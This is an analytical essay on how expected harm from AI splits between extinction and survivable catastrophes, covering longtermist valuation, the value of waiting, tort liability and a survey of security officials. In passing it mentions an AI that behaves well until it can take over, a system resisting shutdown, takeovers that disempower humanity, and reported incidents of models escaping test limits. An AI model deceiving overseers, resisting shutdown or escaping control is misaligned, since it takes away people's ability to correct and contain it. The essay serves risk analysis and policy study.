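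"The Case for Strong Longtermism" estimates the value of spending on AI safety using deliberately cautious numbers. It puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at 0.1% this century, although it says experts tend to put it between 1% and 10%. It also assumes that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1% of these catastrophes, which lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, the paper's lowest estimate, that is worth a billion lives, or 100 lives for every $100. Malaria bed nets save about 0.025 lives for the same money. At this estimate, further spending on asteroid detection or pandemic preparedness does worse than bed nets, so AI is the paper's example that depends least on an enormous future population. It also has the weakest evidence, since the paper acknowledges that nobody has hard data on what spending on AI safety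 achieves.

### A modest future is enough

Dividing expected harm does not require anything like these numbers. The formula for people alive today needs only one change, which is to count the lost future along with the deaths in extinction:

extinction's share of expected harm = e(1 + V) / (e(1 + V) + c × m)

As before, e is the probability of extinction, c the probability of a global catastrophe short of extinction, and m the average share of people such a catastrophe kills. The table uses the 2022 tournament's median forecasts for AI by 2100, with m at 25%.

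| Group | V = 0 | V = 1 | V = 3 | V = 10 | V = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 57% | 73% | 84% | 94% | 99% |
| Superforecasters | 46% | 63% | 78% | 91% | 99% |
| AI experts with the best reciprocal scores | 26% | 41% | 58% | 79% | 97% |
| Superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores | 17% | 29% | 45% | 69% | 95% |

Extinction makes up most of the expected harm for every group at V = 10, which is equivalent to 80 billion future lives, or roughly eight centuries with ten billion births in each. Raising the number of future lives to Bostrom's 10¹⁶ increases extinction's share for the superforecasters only from 91% to nearly 100%.

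The formula leaves out disasters that kill less than 10% of humanity, but they would have to be very deadly to change this result. With V at 10, the superforecasters' medians imply expected harm equivalent to 334 million deaths from extinction and 35 million from larger survivable catastrophes. Smaller AI disasters would therefore have to cause about 300 million expected deaths by 2100 to bring extinction's share of the total harm down to half.

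Future lives also don't have to count as much as present ones. If 10¹⁴ people would otherwise live, V is 10 even if each counts for only 1/1,250 as much as someone alive today.

Ordinary economic discounting, however, keeps V very low. Suppose that the population stays constant, that people alive today have an average of 40 years left and a constant yearly chance of dying, and that we count years of life. V is then 1/40 divided by the yearly discount rate. At a 3% rate, V is 0.8, and extinction's share is 71% using the AI experts' medians but 27% using those of the best-scoring superforecasters. Reaching V = 10 requires a rate of 0.25% or less. Discounting future people's lives at the rates economists commonly use for money therefore gives an answer closer to the present-focused one, however long humanity lasts.

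### Catastrophes with lasting damage

Parfit's comparison assumes that the survivors of the 99% war eventually rebuild. If they never do, that war also destroys most of the future. Let r be the chance that a catastrophe short of extinction prevents recovery, and suppose that failing to recover costs the whole of V. Such catastrophes then contribute c × (m + r × V), and extinction's share becomes

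e(1 + V) / (e(1 + V) + c × (m + r × V))

When V is very large, this is almost exactly e / (e + c × r). Adding more future lives no longer increases extinction's share, because they raise the harm from both outcomes in the same proportion. The next table uses V = 12,500.

| Group | r = 0 | r = 1% | r = 10% | r = 33% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 100% | 97% | 77% | 50% |
| Superforecasters | 100% | 96% | 68% | 39% |
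| AI experts with the best reciprocal scores | 100% | 90% | 47% | 21% |
| Superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores | 100% | 84% | 34% | 13% |

On the AI experts' medians, catastrophes short of extinction are three times as likely as extinction, so the two carry the same expected long-run loss if such a catastrophe does a third as much long-run damage as extinction (r = 1/3). For the best-scoring superforecasters, the expected losses are equal when r is only 5%.

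A higher r moves harm from extinction to other irreversible outcomes, so irreversible outcomes together still account for nearly all the long-run loss. Rodriguez's work suggests that survivors would very probably avoid dying out, but nobody has a good estimate of how often they would stagnate permanently.

Permanent disempowerment affects the division in the same way. Greenblatt guessed that AI takeovers would leave some people alive three times as often as they caused extinction. If every takeover destroyed the value of the future, extinction would account for only a quarter of the long-run loss from takeovers, and the number of deaths would be a poor guide to the harm.

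Disasters from which humanity recovers could still matter in the long run if they left the future slightly smaller or poorer. The economists Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden argue that wars and famines in the coming decades could reduce the number of future lives by an amount within one or two orders of magnitude of the loss from extinction, as Thorstad (2023) reports in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. That means losing roughly 1% to 10% of the future on average. At 10%, survivable disasters would make up about a quarter of the expected harm using the AI experts' median forecasts, and about two thirds using those of the best-scoring superforecasters. This seems the most promising argument for giving survivable disasters a large share of the expected harm when future generations are counted. It assumes that the population never makes up its losses, which is plausible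 if birth rates stay low.

### Does continuing danger shorten the future?

The large estimates of V assume that humanity will survive for a very long time if it gets through this century. David Thorstad, a philosopher, points out in *High risk, low reward* that this fits badly with the belief that extinction is likely. Suppose every century has the same value and the same risk q of extinction. The expected number of further centuries is then

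(1 − q) / q

which is 999 if the risk is 0.1% per century but only 4 if it is 20%, a level that some prominent writers on existential risk believe we face now. With ten billion lives in each century, four centuries give a V of 5.

Even then, extinction accounts for 89% of the harm from AI using the AI experts' medians and 55% using those of the best-scoring superforecasters. Few forecasters in the tournament thought the total risk was as high as 20%. If the risk of extinction from any cause continued after 2100 at the rate implied by the tournament's medians (6% by 2100 for experts and 1% for superforecasters), V would be about 15 for the experts and 95 for the superforecasters, and extinction's share of the harm from AI would be 96% and 99%, respectively.

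Thorstad's objection is much stronger against claims about the value of *reducing* the risk. Suppose we remove a fraction f of this century's risk, q. The chance of getting through the century rises by f × q, and getting through it is worth 1/q centuries on average, counting this one. The product is f, so halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk starts at 20% or at 2%. In this model, the greater danger now and the shorter future afterwards cancel out, although people who believe the danger is high usually think this makes reducing it more valuable.

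The result changes if later centuries are more valuable, for instance because more people live in them. If value grows by the same amount each century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth half as much as our century when the risk is 20%, and 500 times as much as our century when it is 0.02%. If value instead stays constant and the risk is 20%, lowering the risk by a tenth in this century and all later ones is worth only five ninths as much as our century.

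*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* examines Bostrom's claim that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. The arithmetic is correct if the reduction gives humanity an extra 1-in-100-million chance of surviving for the whole billion years. But to have even that small a chance of surviving all ten million centuries, humanity would need a risk below about two in a million in each one. Thorstad calls the claim misleading, though not strictly false, because it concerns cumulative risk, the chance of disaster at some point in the whole period, whereas people today can substantially change only the risk in their own and nearby centuries. The same problem affects the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of strong longtermism, which gets 100 trillion expected lives from a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years.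 If the risk is constant, it must be less than one in a million per century to give humanity that chance.

The usual reply is that the risk will not stay constant. According to the "time of perils" hypothesis, humanity has technologies that could destroy it and has not yet learned to manage them, but after a few dangerous centuries it will be much safer. With a risk of 20% per century now and 0.1% afterwards, Thorstad's model gives a V of about 800 if the danger lasts two centuries, 140 if it lasts ten and 5 if it lasts fifty. He illustrates this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. Someone who faces that risk only this weekend should do everything possible to survive until Monday, but someone who faces it every day for a year will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

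There are reasons to expect the risk to fall. *Time of perils*, a wiki entry, quotes Carl Shulman's view that wealth and technology will protect humanity completely from natural disasters, and that existential risk will probably approach zero within a few centuries. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, rich societies spend more and more on safety, because extra consumption is worth less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad replies that the main dangers come from new technology rather than consumption, and that governments may spend less on safety than would be optimal in the model. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could deflect them towards it. If today's risk is high because technology has become so powerful, the more powerful technology of later centuries might make it higher still.

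Advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing every other risk. Thorstad leaves this possibility aside because it raises too many questions for one paper. If people could not overrule the AI system, they would be safe from those other risks but permanently disempowered.

The hypothesis can matter even if it is unlikely. Someone who gives a 1% chance to two dangerous centuries followed by safe ones, and otherwise expects a 20% risk forever, should use an average V of about 13. Thorstad's arguments therefore weaken the claim that V is in the millions much more than the claim that it is at least 10.

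The lowest estimate comes from demography. Birth rates have fallen below two children per woman in most rich countries and are falling elsewhere. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if the worldwide average settles at 1.66, only another 20 to 30 billion people will ever be born. Thorstad uses this result to challenge the usual, higher estimates. V would then be about 3, and extinction would account for 84% of expected harm on the AI experts' medians but 45% on those of the best-scoring superforecasters. The projection is very uncertain because it assumes that current habits continue until the population dwindles away. Groups with large families could become a bigger part of the population, or technology could make raising children easier, though Thorstad reports that many demographers doubt both. The projection also leaves out digital minds.

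### Is it a loss if people never exist?

All of this assumes that preventing a good life from ever starting is a loss. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but nobody is harmed by never being born. V is then zero, and expected harm again divides roughly evenly on the main medians.

The view faces what Parfit calls the non-identity problem. Large policy choices change who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations different people exist than would have otherwise. Suppose a government adopts an energy policy that causes a catastrophe centuries from now. The victims would never have existed under a safer policy, so if their lives were worth living, the policy was not worse for any of them. Parfit thought there must be a moral objection to such a policy, but admitted he had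 not found the principle behind it.

Some people respond by counting harm to whoever does exist in the future, while still denying that failing to create people is a loss. On this view, survivable disasters can matter more in the long run than extinction, because extinction leaves no later generations to suffer, while a collapse could leave many generations in poverty. If the hardship after a collapse were as bad in total as the deaths of three quarters of the people alive today, extinction's share of expected harm would fall from 57% to 25%, using the AI experts' median estimates. This view would also make a permanent AI dictatorship over billions of people worse than a quick extinction if their lives were bad enough.

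*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* lists reasons why extinction might be worse than its death toll suggests, even on person-affecting views. Extinction could harm people in ways other than shortening their lives, and some people might live extremely long and happy lives if it were avoided. Some things besides well-being may also be valuable and depend on humanity continuing. These considerations would have the same effect as a small V, and with the main medians, even V = 1 raises extinction's share to 73% for the AI experts and 63% for the superforecasters.

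Many people are unsure which view is right. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that future lives count fully, and a 90% chance that they do not count at all, might use a tenth of V. With 10¹⁴ future lives, that is still 1,250, so extinction would dominate even for a person who mostly rejects longtermism. Averaging moral theories like this is controversial, partly because the theory with the largest numbers nearly always determines the result.

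### Would the future be worth having?

V is an average over all the ways the future could go, including bad ones. If there were a 60% chance of a future worth 100 times the present population and a 40% chance of one that is bad by the same amount, V would be 20 rather than 100. If bad futures outweighed good ones, V would be negative, and if it fell below −1, extinction would count as a benefit in the formula.

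Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, assume that extinction would be very bad in expectation, but they name several authors who disagree. David Benatar, for example, argues that coming into existence is always a harm. Others fear that a civilisation spread across space could contain enormous suffering. Nobody can settle this with data. But a person does not need to be very optimistic to get a V of 10, if the future could be large and is somewhat more likely to be good than bad.

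AI systems would still exist after an AI takeover, and the value of their lives could offset part of the loss. Greaves and MacAskill count AI successors as part of the future population if their moral status is at least comparable to ours. If a takeover killed all humans, and the lives of the AI systems that followed were half as valuable in total as our descendants' would have been, the loss would be 1 + V/2. At V = 10, this lowers extinction's share from 94% to 89% using the AI experts' medians, and from 69% to 55% using those of the best-scoring superforecasters. If the AI systems were not conscious, or suffered, their existence would not reduce the loss.

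Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) says that if humans alone died out, another species on Earth would more likely than not develop a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years available. It also puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of space, if nobody from Earth did, at about even. Both possibilities make a pandemic that kills only humans less of a loss to the universe. They offset less of the loss if AI causes the extinction, because an expanding AI system might destroy other species on Earth and take resources that aliens would have used well.

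Forethought mainly argues that survival secures only part of the future's potential value. It expresses the future's expected value as S × F, where S is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and F is the expected value of the future if we avoid that loss, as a share of the best future that is realistically possible. If S is 80% and F is 10%, raising F by one percentage point adds eight times as much value as raising S by one point. With the same figures, the risk of not surviving reduces expected value by 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best possible value. The risk of surviving but falling short of the best future reduces it by 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

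These numbers are illustrative, and Forethought concedes that the weakest part of its case is the claim that anyone can do much to raise F. A future that is just less good than it could have been is also not a harm in the ordinary sense, so it doesn't belong in a division between catastrophe and extinction. But some things that lower F do count as irreversible losses, such as a permanent dictatorship in which most people live tolerably.

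The argument also gives a reason to use a lower V. A world that comes close to extinction is probably badly run, and its future would be worth less than average if it survived. In Forethought's example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. F averages 10% overall, but 95% of catastrophes happen in the badly run world, so the average F of the futures lost to catastrophe is only 1.9%. By the same reasoning, an average V of 10 would become 1.9 in the cases where extinction occurs, and extinction's share would fall to about 79% using the AI experts' medians and 37% using those of the best-scoring superforecasters.

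Forethought mentions a possible correlation in the other direction. If AI needs far less computing power than people think, takeover would be more likely, but a future that avoided it could also achieve more with the same resources. Forethought finds this less convincing. The correction matters a lot for anyone whose V is around 10, but makes almost no difference for anyone whose V is in the thousands.

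### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

Multiplying a loss's probability by its size can lead to absurd choices when the size has no limit, because a large enough loss outweighs everything else, however unlikely it is. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that their argument may depend on how one treats very small probabilities.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment, the public's lower median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was 1 in 30 million. That amounts to about 270 expected deaths if only people alive today count. If 10²⁴ future lives count too, it amounts to more than 30 million billion expected deaths, far more than any survivable disaster could cause. Someone who accepted both that probability and that number of future lives would have to prioritize a danger they considered almost impossible over every war and famine.

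Forecasts between 0.1% and 10% are not tiny in this sense. An American's chance of dying in a car accident over ten years is about 0.1%, and hardly anyone thinks wearing a seat belt is fanatical. A rule that ignored probabilities below 1 in 10,000 would keep the best-scoring superforecasters' 0.088% and every higher forecast for 2100, but it would exclude the superforecasters' one-in-a-million forecast for 2030.

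V can also depend on small probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of 10¹⁸ lives follows from a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System and no chance of anything larger. People who distrust such numbers can count only a future of a few centuries or millennia on Earth, which is enough for V = 10.

The worry is strongest for individual donors. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, giving $100 to AI safety lowers the chance of catastrophe by about one in a trillion. A donor could reasonably prefer to spend the $100 on bed nets, which would have a 1-in-40 chance of saving a life. A government could change the probability of catastrophe by much more. If the returns stayed the same, which they probably would not, spending $100 billion would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is all of the risk that Greaves and MacAskill assume.

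## Should effort be divided in the same proportion as expected harm?

Where the next dollar should go depends on how much harm it would prevent. The danger that accounts for most of the expected harm may not be the best one to spend it on, because people may have no good way to reduce it.

Suppose irreversible outcomes account for 80 million expected deaths and survivable disasters for 20 million. An extra $1 billion for survivable disasters would prevent 200,000 expected deaths, a second billion 100,000 and a third 50,000, because the cheapest measures are funded first. For irreversible outcomes, where researchers have fewer proven methods, the figures are 80,000, 70,000 and 60,000. To prevent the most expected deaths, someone with $3 billion should put $2 billion into survivable disasters and $1 billion into irreversible outcomes, even though irreversible outcomes account for four fifths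 of the expected harm. A fourth billion should go to irreversible outcomes, where it would prevent 70,000 expected deaths rather than 50,000.

Dividing money in proportion to expected harm is best in one special case, when each doubling of spending removes the same percentage of the original harm in every class. The benefit of an extra dollar in a class is then proportional to the original harm divided by current spending, so it is the same in every class when spending is proportional to harm. Nobody has shown that AI risks behave this way.

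### What the 2022 forecasters would have funded

Before and after the 2022 tournament, its organisers asked participants how they would divide resources among several global risks. Separate questions covered an extra $10,000, 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was yet spending anything on catastrophic risks.

Hadshar reports that superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share on every question, except when superforecasters divided the $50 billion after the tournament. They then gave the most to nuclear weapons and the second most to AI. Yet the superforecasters thought that extinction from AI was unlikely and that a nuclear catastrophe was more likely than an AI one.

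Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters considered AI underfunded. Nuclear weapons had received attention for decades, so an extra researcher might achieve more on AI. If nothing had yet been spent on any risk, the larger danger would come first. The answers fit this explanation, but superforecasters may also have cared particularly about extinction, where they considered AI the greater danger. The largest of several shares can also be less than half of the total.

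*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth* uses the tournament's forecasts to estimate the value of reducing these risks, counting only people alive today and discounting the future at 3% a year. It values removing 1% of the catastrophic risk by 2050 at $8.4 billion for AI and $21 billion for nuclear weapons. On these assumptions, an extra dollar spent on AI risk does more good than one spent on nuclear risk only if it removes more than two and a half times as large a share of the risk.

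### Disasters as warnings

Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel expected that a survivable disaster could prompt people to prevent an irreversible loss. If they are right, the two kinds of harm are not independent.

Suppose the chance of extinction from AI is 3% if no earlier disaster prompts safeguards and 1.5% if one does, and that the chance of such a disaster is 60%. The overall risk is 2.1%. If governments prepared better responses and so cut the risk after a disaster to 1%, the overall risk would fall to 1.8%. That would prevent 24 million expected deaths without making the first disaster any less likely.

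With the same numbers, a measure that prevented only the survivable disaster would raise the risk of extinction from 2.1% to 3%. A near miss that people investigate properly could prompt the same safeguards as a disaster without the deaths, so this is a good reason to report and study small failures rather than to let disasters happen. A real disaster could also leave society less able to cope with the next one.

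Some people who work in national security doubt that warnings will be clear or that governments will act on them. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 professionals, most of them current or former US officials. 39% were confident that reliable warning signs would come before AI with human-level abilities in every field, and 39% were sceptical. In written answers, respondents complained that no threshold or process exists for turning a warning sign into a decision.

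Partial evidence came in July and August 2026, after the survey had closed, when AI developers and testers disclosed several incidents in which advanced models had escaped the limits of a test and acted on real computer systems. A congressional subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. More than 1,000 researchers and engineers at AI companies signed a letter about pacing AI development. These responses show that warnings can attract attention within weeks, but they were requests and inquiries, not protective rules.

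### The value of waiting

Learning from mistakes works only if people can still change course. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows how much people will value it in the future. They showed that even someone who doesn't mind risk should expect a larger benefit before taking a step that cannot be undone, because they won't be able to reverse it if they later learn it was a mistake.

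In a hypothetical example, a technology has an 80% chance of being safe and worth 100, and a 20% chance of being dangerous and doing 300 in harm. Waiting a year reduces the benefit by 10. The table shows the expected value of each choice.

| Situation | Launch now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is permanent, and a year of study shows whether the technology is dangerous | 20 | 72 |
| The same, but people can withdraw a dangerous technology after a year, having lost only 30 | 74 | 72 |
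| The harm is permanent, and a year of study shows nothing | 20 | 12 |

Waiting is far better than launching now when the harm is permanent *and* people learn something in the meantime. If either condition fails, launching now is better. A simple cost-benefit comparison would favour launching now in every row, because its expected value is always positive.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be harmful. If the harm appears, some sectors that have switched will be unable to go back. Leaving out differences in how well the technology suits each sector, one should switch when

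N − O > μ × λ × η × L

N and O are the yearly output of the new and old technologies, so the left side is the immediate gain. On the right, μ is the current probability that the technology is harmful, λ is the yearly rate at which the harm would appear if so, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. L is the total loss from being stuck:

L = O / (ρ − g₁) + (δ − 1) × N / (ρ − g₂)

Here ρ is the discount rate, g₁ and g₂ are the growth rates of the old and new technologies, and δ is the yearly damage as a multiple of the new technology's output.

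Suppose O is 1, N is 1.5, and the damage would be twice the new technology's output. The discount rate is 5%, and output grows at 1% a year with the old technology and 3% with the new one. Being stuck with the new technology costs 25 in lost output from the old one and 75 in lasting damage, or 100 in total. If μ is 20%, λ is 10% and η is 50%, the expected loss is 1 a year against a gain of 0.5, so the sector should wait. Each year without harm makes the new technology look safer, and its advantage over the old one grows. With these numbers, the sector should switch after about five and a half years. If it could always switch back, η would be zero and it should switch immediately.

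Faster progress can make a longer delay best. If the new technology grows at 4% instead of 3%, the best delay rises to about nine and a half years. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster growth increases the loss from being stuck with it. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable compared with the next few years, so a short delay sacrifices relatively less.

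In this model, private companies would switch to the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A government could correct this with a separate tax for each sector. If it couldn't tailor its rules so closely, it might still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk had fallen.

The result depends on "no news is good news", the assumption that a technology's dangers would tend to become apparent over time. That is reasonable for disinformation or cyberattacks, but much less so for an AI system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to take over, since years without an incident would then be weak evidence of safety. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn equally fast however widely they use the technology. If people learn mainly through use, as Bostrom expects with advanced AI, they may learn more from a cautious trial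 than from waiting. The model also measures the harm from delay as lost output, so it leaves out anyone who dies because a medical advance came late.

### Damages for a harm nobody can sue over

Liability normally gives companies a reason to be careful, because they expect to pay for the harm they cause. That reason weakens as the possible disaster gets larger. At $10 million per death, an AI system that killed a million people would create $10 trillion in liability. Weil, a law professor, points out in the magazine Noema that such a disaster would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance. Beyond that point, additional deaths would cost the company nothing. After extinction, there would be no courts and nobody left to sue or pay.

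Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, therefore proposes charging companies for these uninsurable risks in cases where courts can still act. A company whose AI system did limited damage would pay compensation for it, plus punitive damages for the much larger disaster it had risked. In its simplest form, the principle is

punitive damages = expected uninsurable harm / probability of a survivable case that reaches court

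Suppose releasing a system carries a 1-in-100-million chance of extinction. At $10 million for each of eight billion lives, the expected harm is $800 million. Suppose the release also carries a 10% chance of a smaller accident that causes $50 million in damage and leads to a lawsuit. The punitive damages would be $8 billion. With compensation alone, the company expects to pay $5 million, so it would spend at most that much to prevent the accident. With punitive damages, it expects to pay $805 million and has reason to spend up to that amount on safety.

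The simple version has a flaw, which a reader of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* raised with Weil. A company might prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the risk of catastrophe. In the example, cutting the chance of the accident from 10% to 1% would lower the company's expected damages by more than $700 million if the award stayed at $8 billion, even if extinction remained just as likely. The public would also be less likely to get the warning that such an accident provides.

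Weil agrees that this is a danger, and replies that the formula should give heavy weight to elasticity, which is how much the uninsurable risk falls when a company reduces a particular compensable harm. If halving the chance of some accident would also halve the risk of catastrophe, the elasticity is 1 and the award should be large, but if the risk of catastrophe would stay the same, the elasticity is zero and there should be no punitive damages. A system that resisted being switched off might justify a large award, while one that libelled somebody would not. This answers the objection in principle, but courts would have to estimate the elasticity with very little evidence.

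They would also need a probability of extinction. The tournament's two main medians differ by a factor of eight, so the awards would too. The sums also quickly become impossible to pay. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, the expected harm from extinction by 2100 is about $300 trillion, more than twice the world's yearly output. Even a small company's share of that could exceed everything it owns, in which case punitive damages would fail for the same reason as ordinary ones. Weil's more recent framework, which Harvard College (2026) announced for a February talk, is meant to address this by requiring developers to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous.

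Current US law would also have to change. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil explains that victims usually have to prove negligence and that courts can award punitive damages only in limited circumstances. He wants strict liability, under which a developer pays even if nobody can prove it was negligent. He says most objections come from people who doubt either that AI poses a catastrophic risk or that lawmakers would accept the plan.

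Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung have a different objection, which is that liability can do only a limited amount about advanced AI and should mainly fill gaps until regulators have proper rules. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, answers that liability deals directly with the central problem. But it can do so only if a survivable failure comes first, because the company would never pay damages after a permanent takeover. Rules that apply before release therefore seem necessary as well.

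### How much risk would national security professionals accept?

Weil's proposal puts a price on risk, but a government might instead set a level of risk above which development should not continue. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) states that engineers and officials have used agreed limits for nuclear systems since the Cold War, but that governments have none for AI.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 people from April to July 2026 and asked what limit they would choose. Most of the respondents (87%) had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. Twenty-six percent of respondents thought AI had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that would kill more than 10 million people before 2050. Most put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%.

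They also said how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI.

| Highest acceptable risk | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | 35% |
| 1% to below 5% | About 15% |
| 5% or higher (including 12% who accepted 20% or higher) | 26% |
| Too uncertain to say | 24% |

*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release for the survey, says that 61% considered the risk at or above their own limit. That figure covers only the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions. About 25 of them put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 9 put it in the same range and 22 put it lower. The 61% is therefore 34 people, or 31% of everyone surveyed, and a clear majority did not say the risk was too high.

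The organisers recruited people through their professional networks and acknowledge that the sample probably contains too many people who already see AI as important. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, supported the work. The results are still useful as a record of how widely people with government experience disagree.

The limits also don't separate survivable disasters from irreversible ones. A catastrophe with more than 10 million deaths could be a war or the end of humanity, and someone who would accept a 5% chance of the war might accept almost no chance of extinction. Respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75%. The press release describes this as a loss of control with no way to regain it. If respondents understood it that way, they thought permanent disempowerment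 was far more likely than extinction.

### Measures that reduce both kinds of harm

Many precautions take effect before anyone can tell how large a disaster will become. The survey's respondents rated testing models as the most effective way to reduce catastrophic risk and international coordination as the least. Testing can show whether a model helps people attack power grids and whether it evades human control. The table sorts some common measures by the harm they are most likely to reduce.

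| Measure | Survivable disasters | Irreversible losses |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models for dangerous abilities before release | Yes | Yes |
| Protecting models and infrastructure from hackers | Yes | Yes |
| Reporting and investigating near misses | Yes | Yes, if people act on the findings |
| Keeping decisions to use nuclear weapons in human hands | Yes | A little, since few forecasters expect nuclear war to kill everyone |
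| Making vaccines faster | Yes | Mainly by preventing collapse after a pandemic |
| Compensation for victims | Yes | No |
| Research on controlling AI far more capable than people | Some | Yes |
| Refuges for survivors | Very little | Yes, unless an AI system is hunting the survivors |

Measures that reduce both survivable and irreversible harm are especially useful when people disagree about how much future generations matter. The next table compares three invented projects that cost the same. It uses the AI experts' figures of 240 million expected deaths from extinction and 180 million from survivable global catastrophes. The last column adds the loss of a future worth ten times the present population.

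| Project | Harm removed, in deaths: only people alive today count | Harm removed, in equivalent deaths: future generations count too |
|---|---|---|
| Testing that removes 1% of both risks | 4.2 million | 28.2 million |
| Control research that removes 1.5% of the extinction risk | 3.6 million | 39.6 million |
| Faster vaccines that remove 2% of the survivable risk | 3.6 million | 3.6 million |

Someone who counts only people alive today should choose testing, and someone who also counts future generations should choose control research. If they had to agree on one project, testing would be a reasonable compromise, because it is the first choice of one and the second choice of the other. The order could easily change with different percentages, and nobody has measured what any of these projects would achieve.
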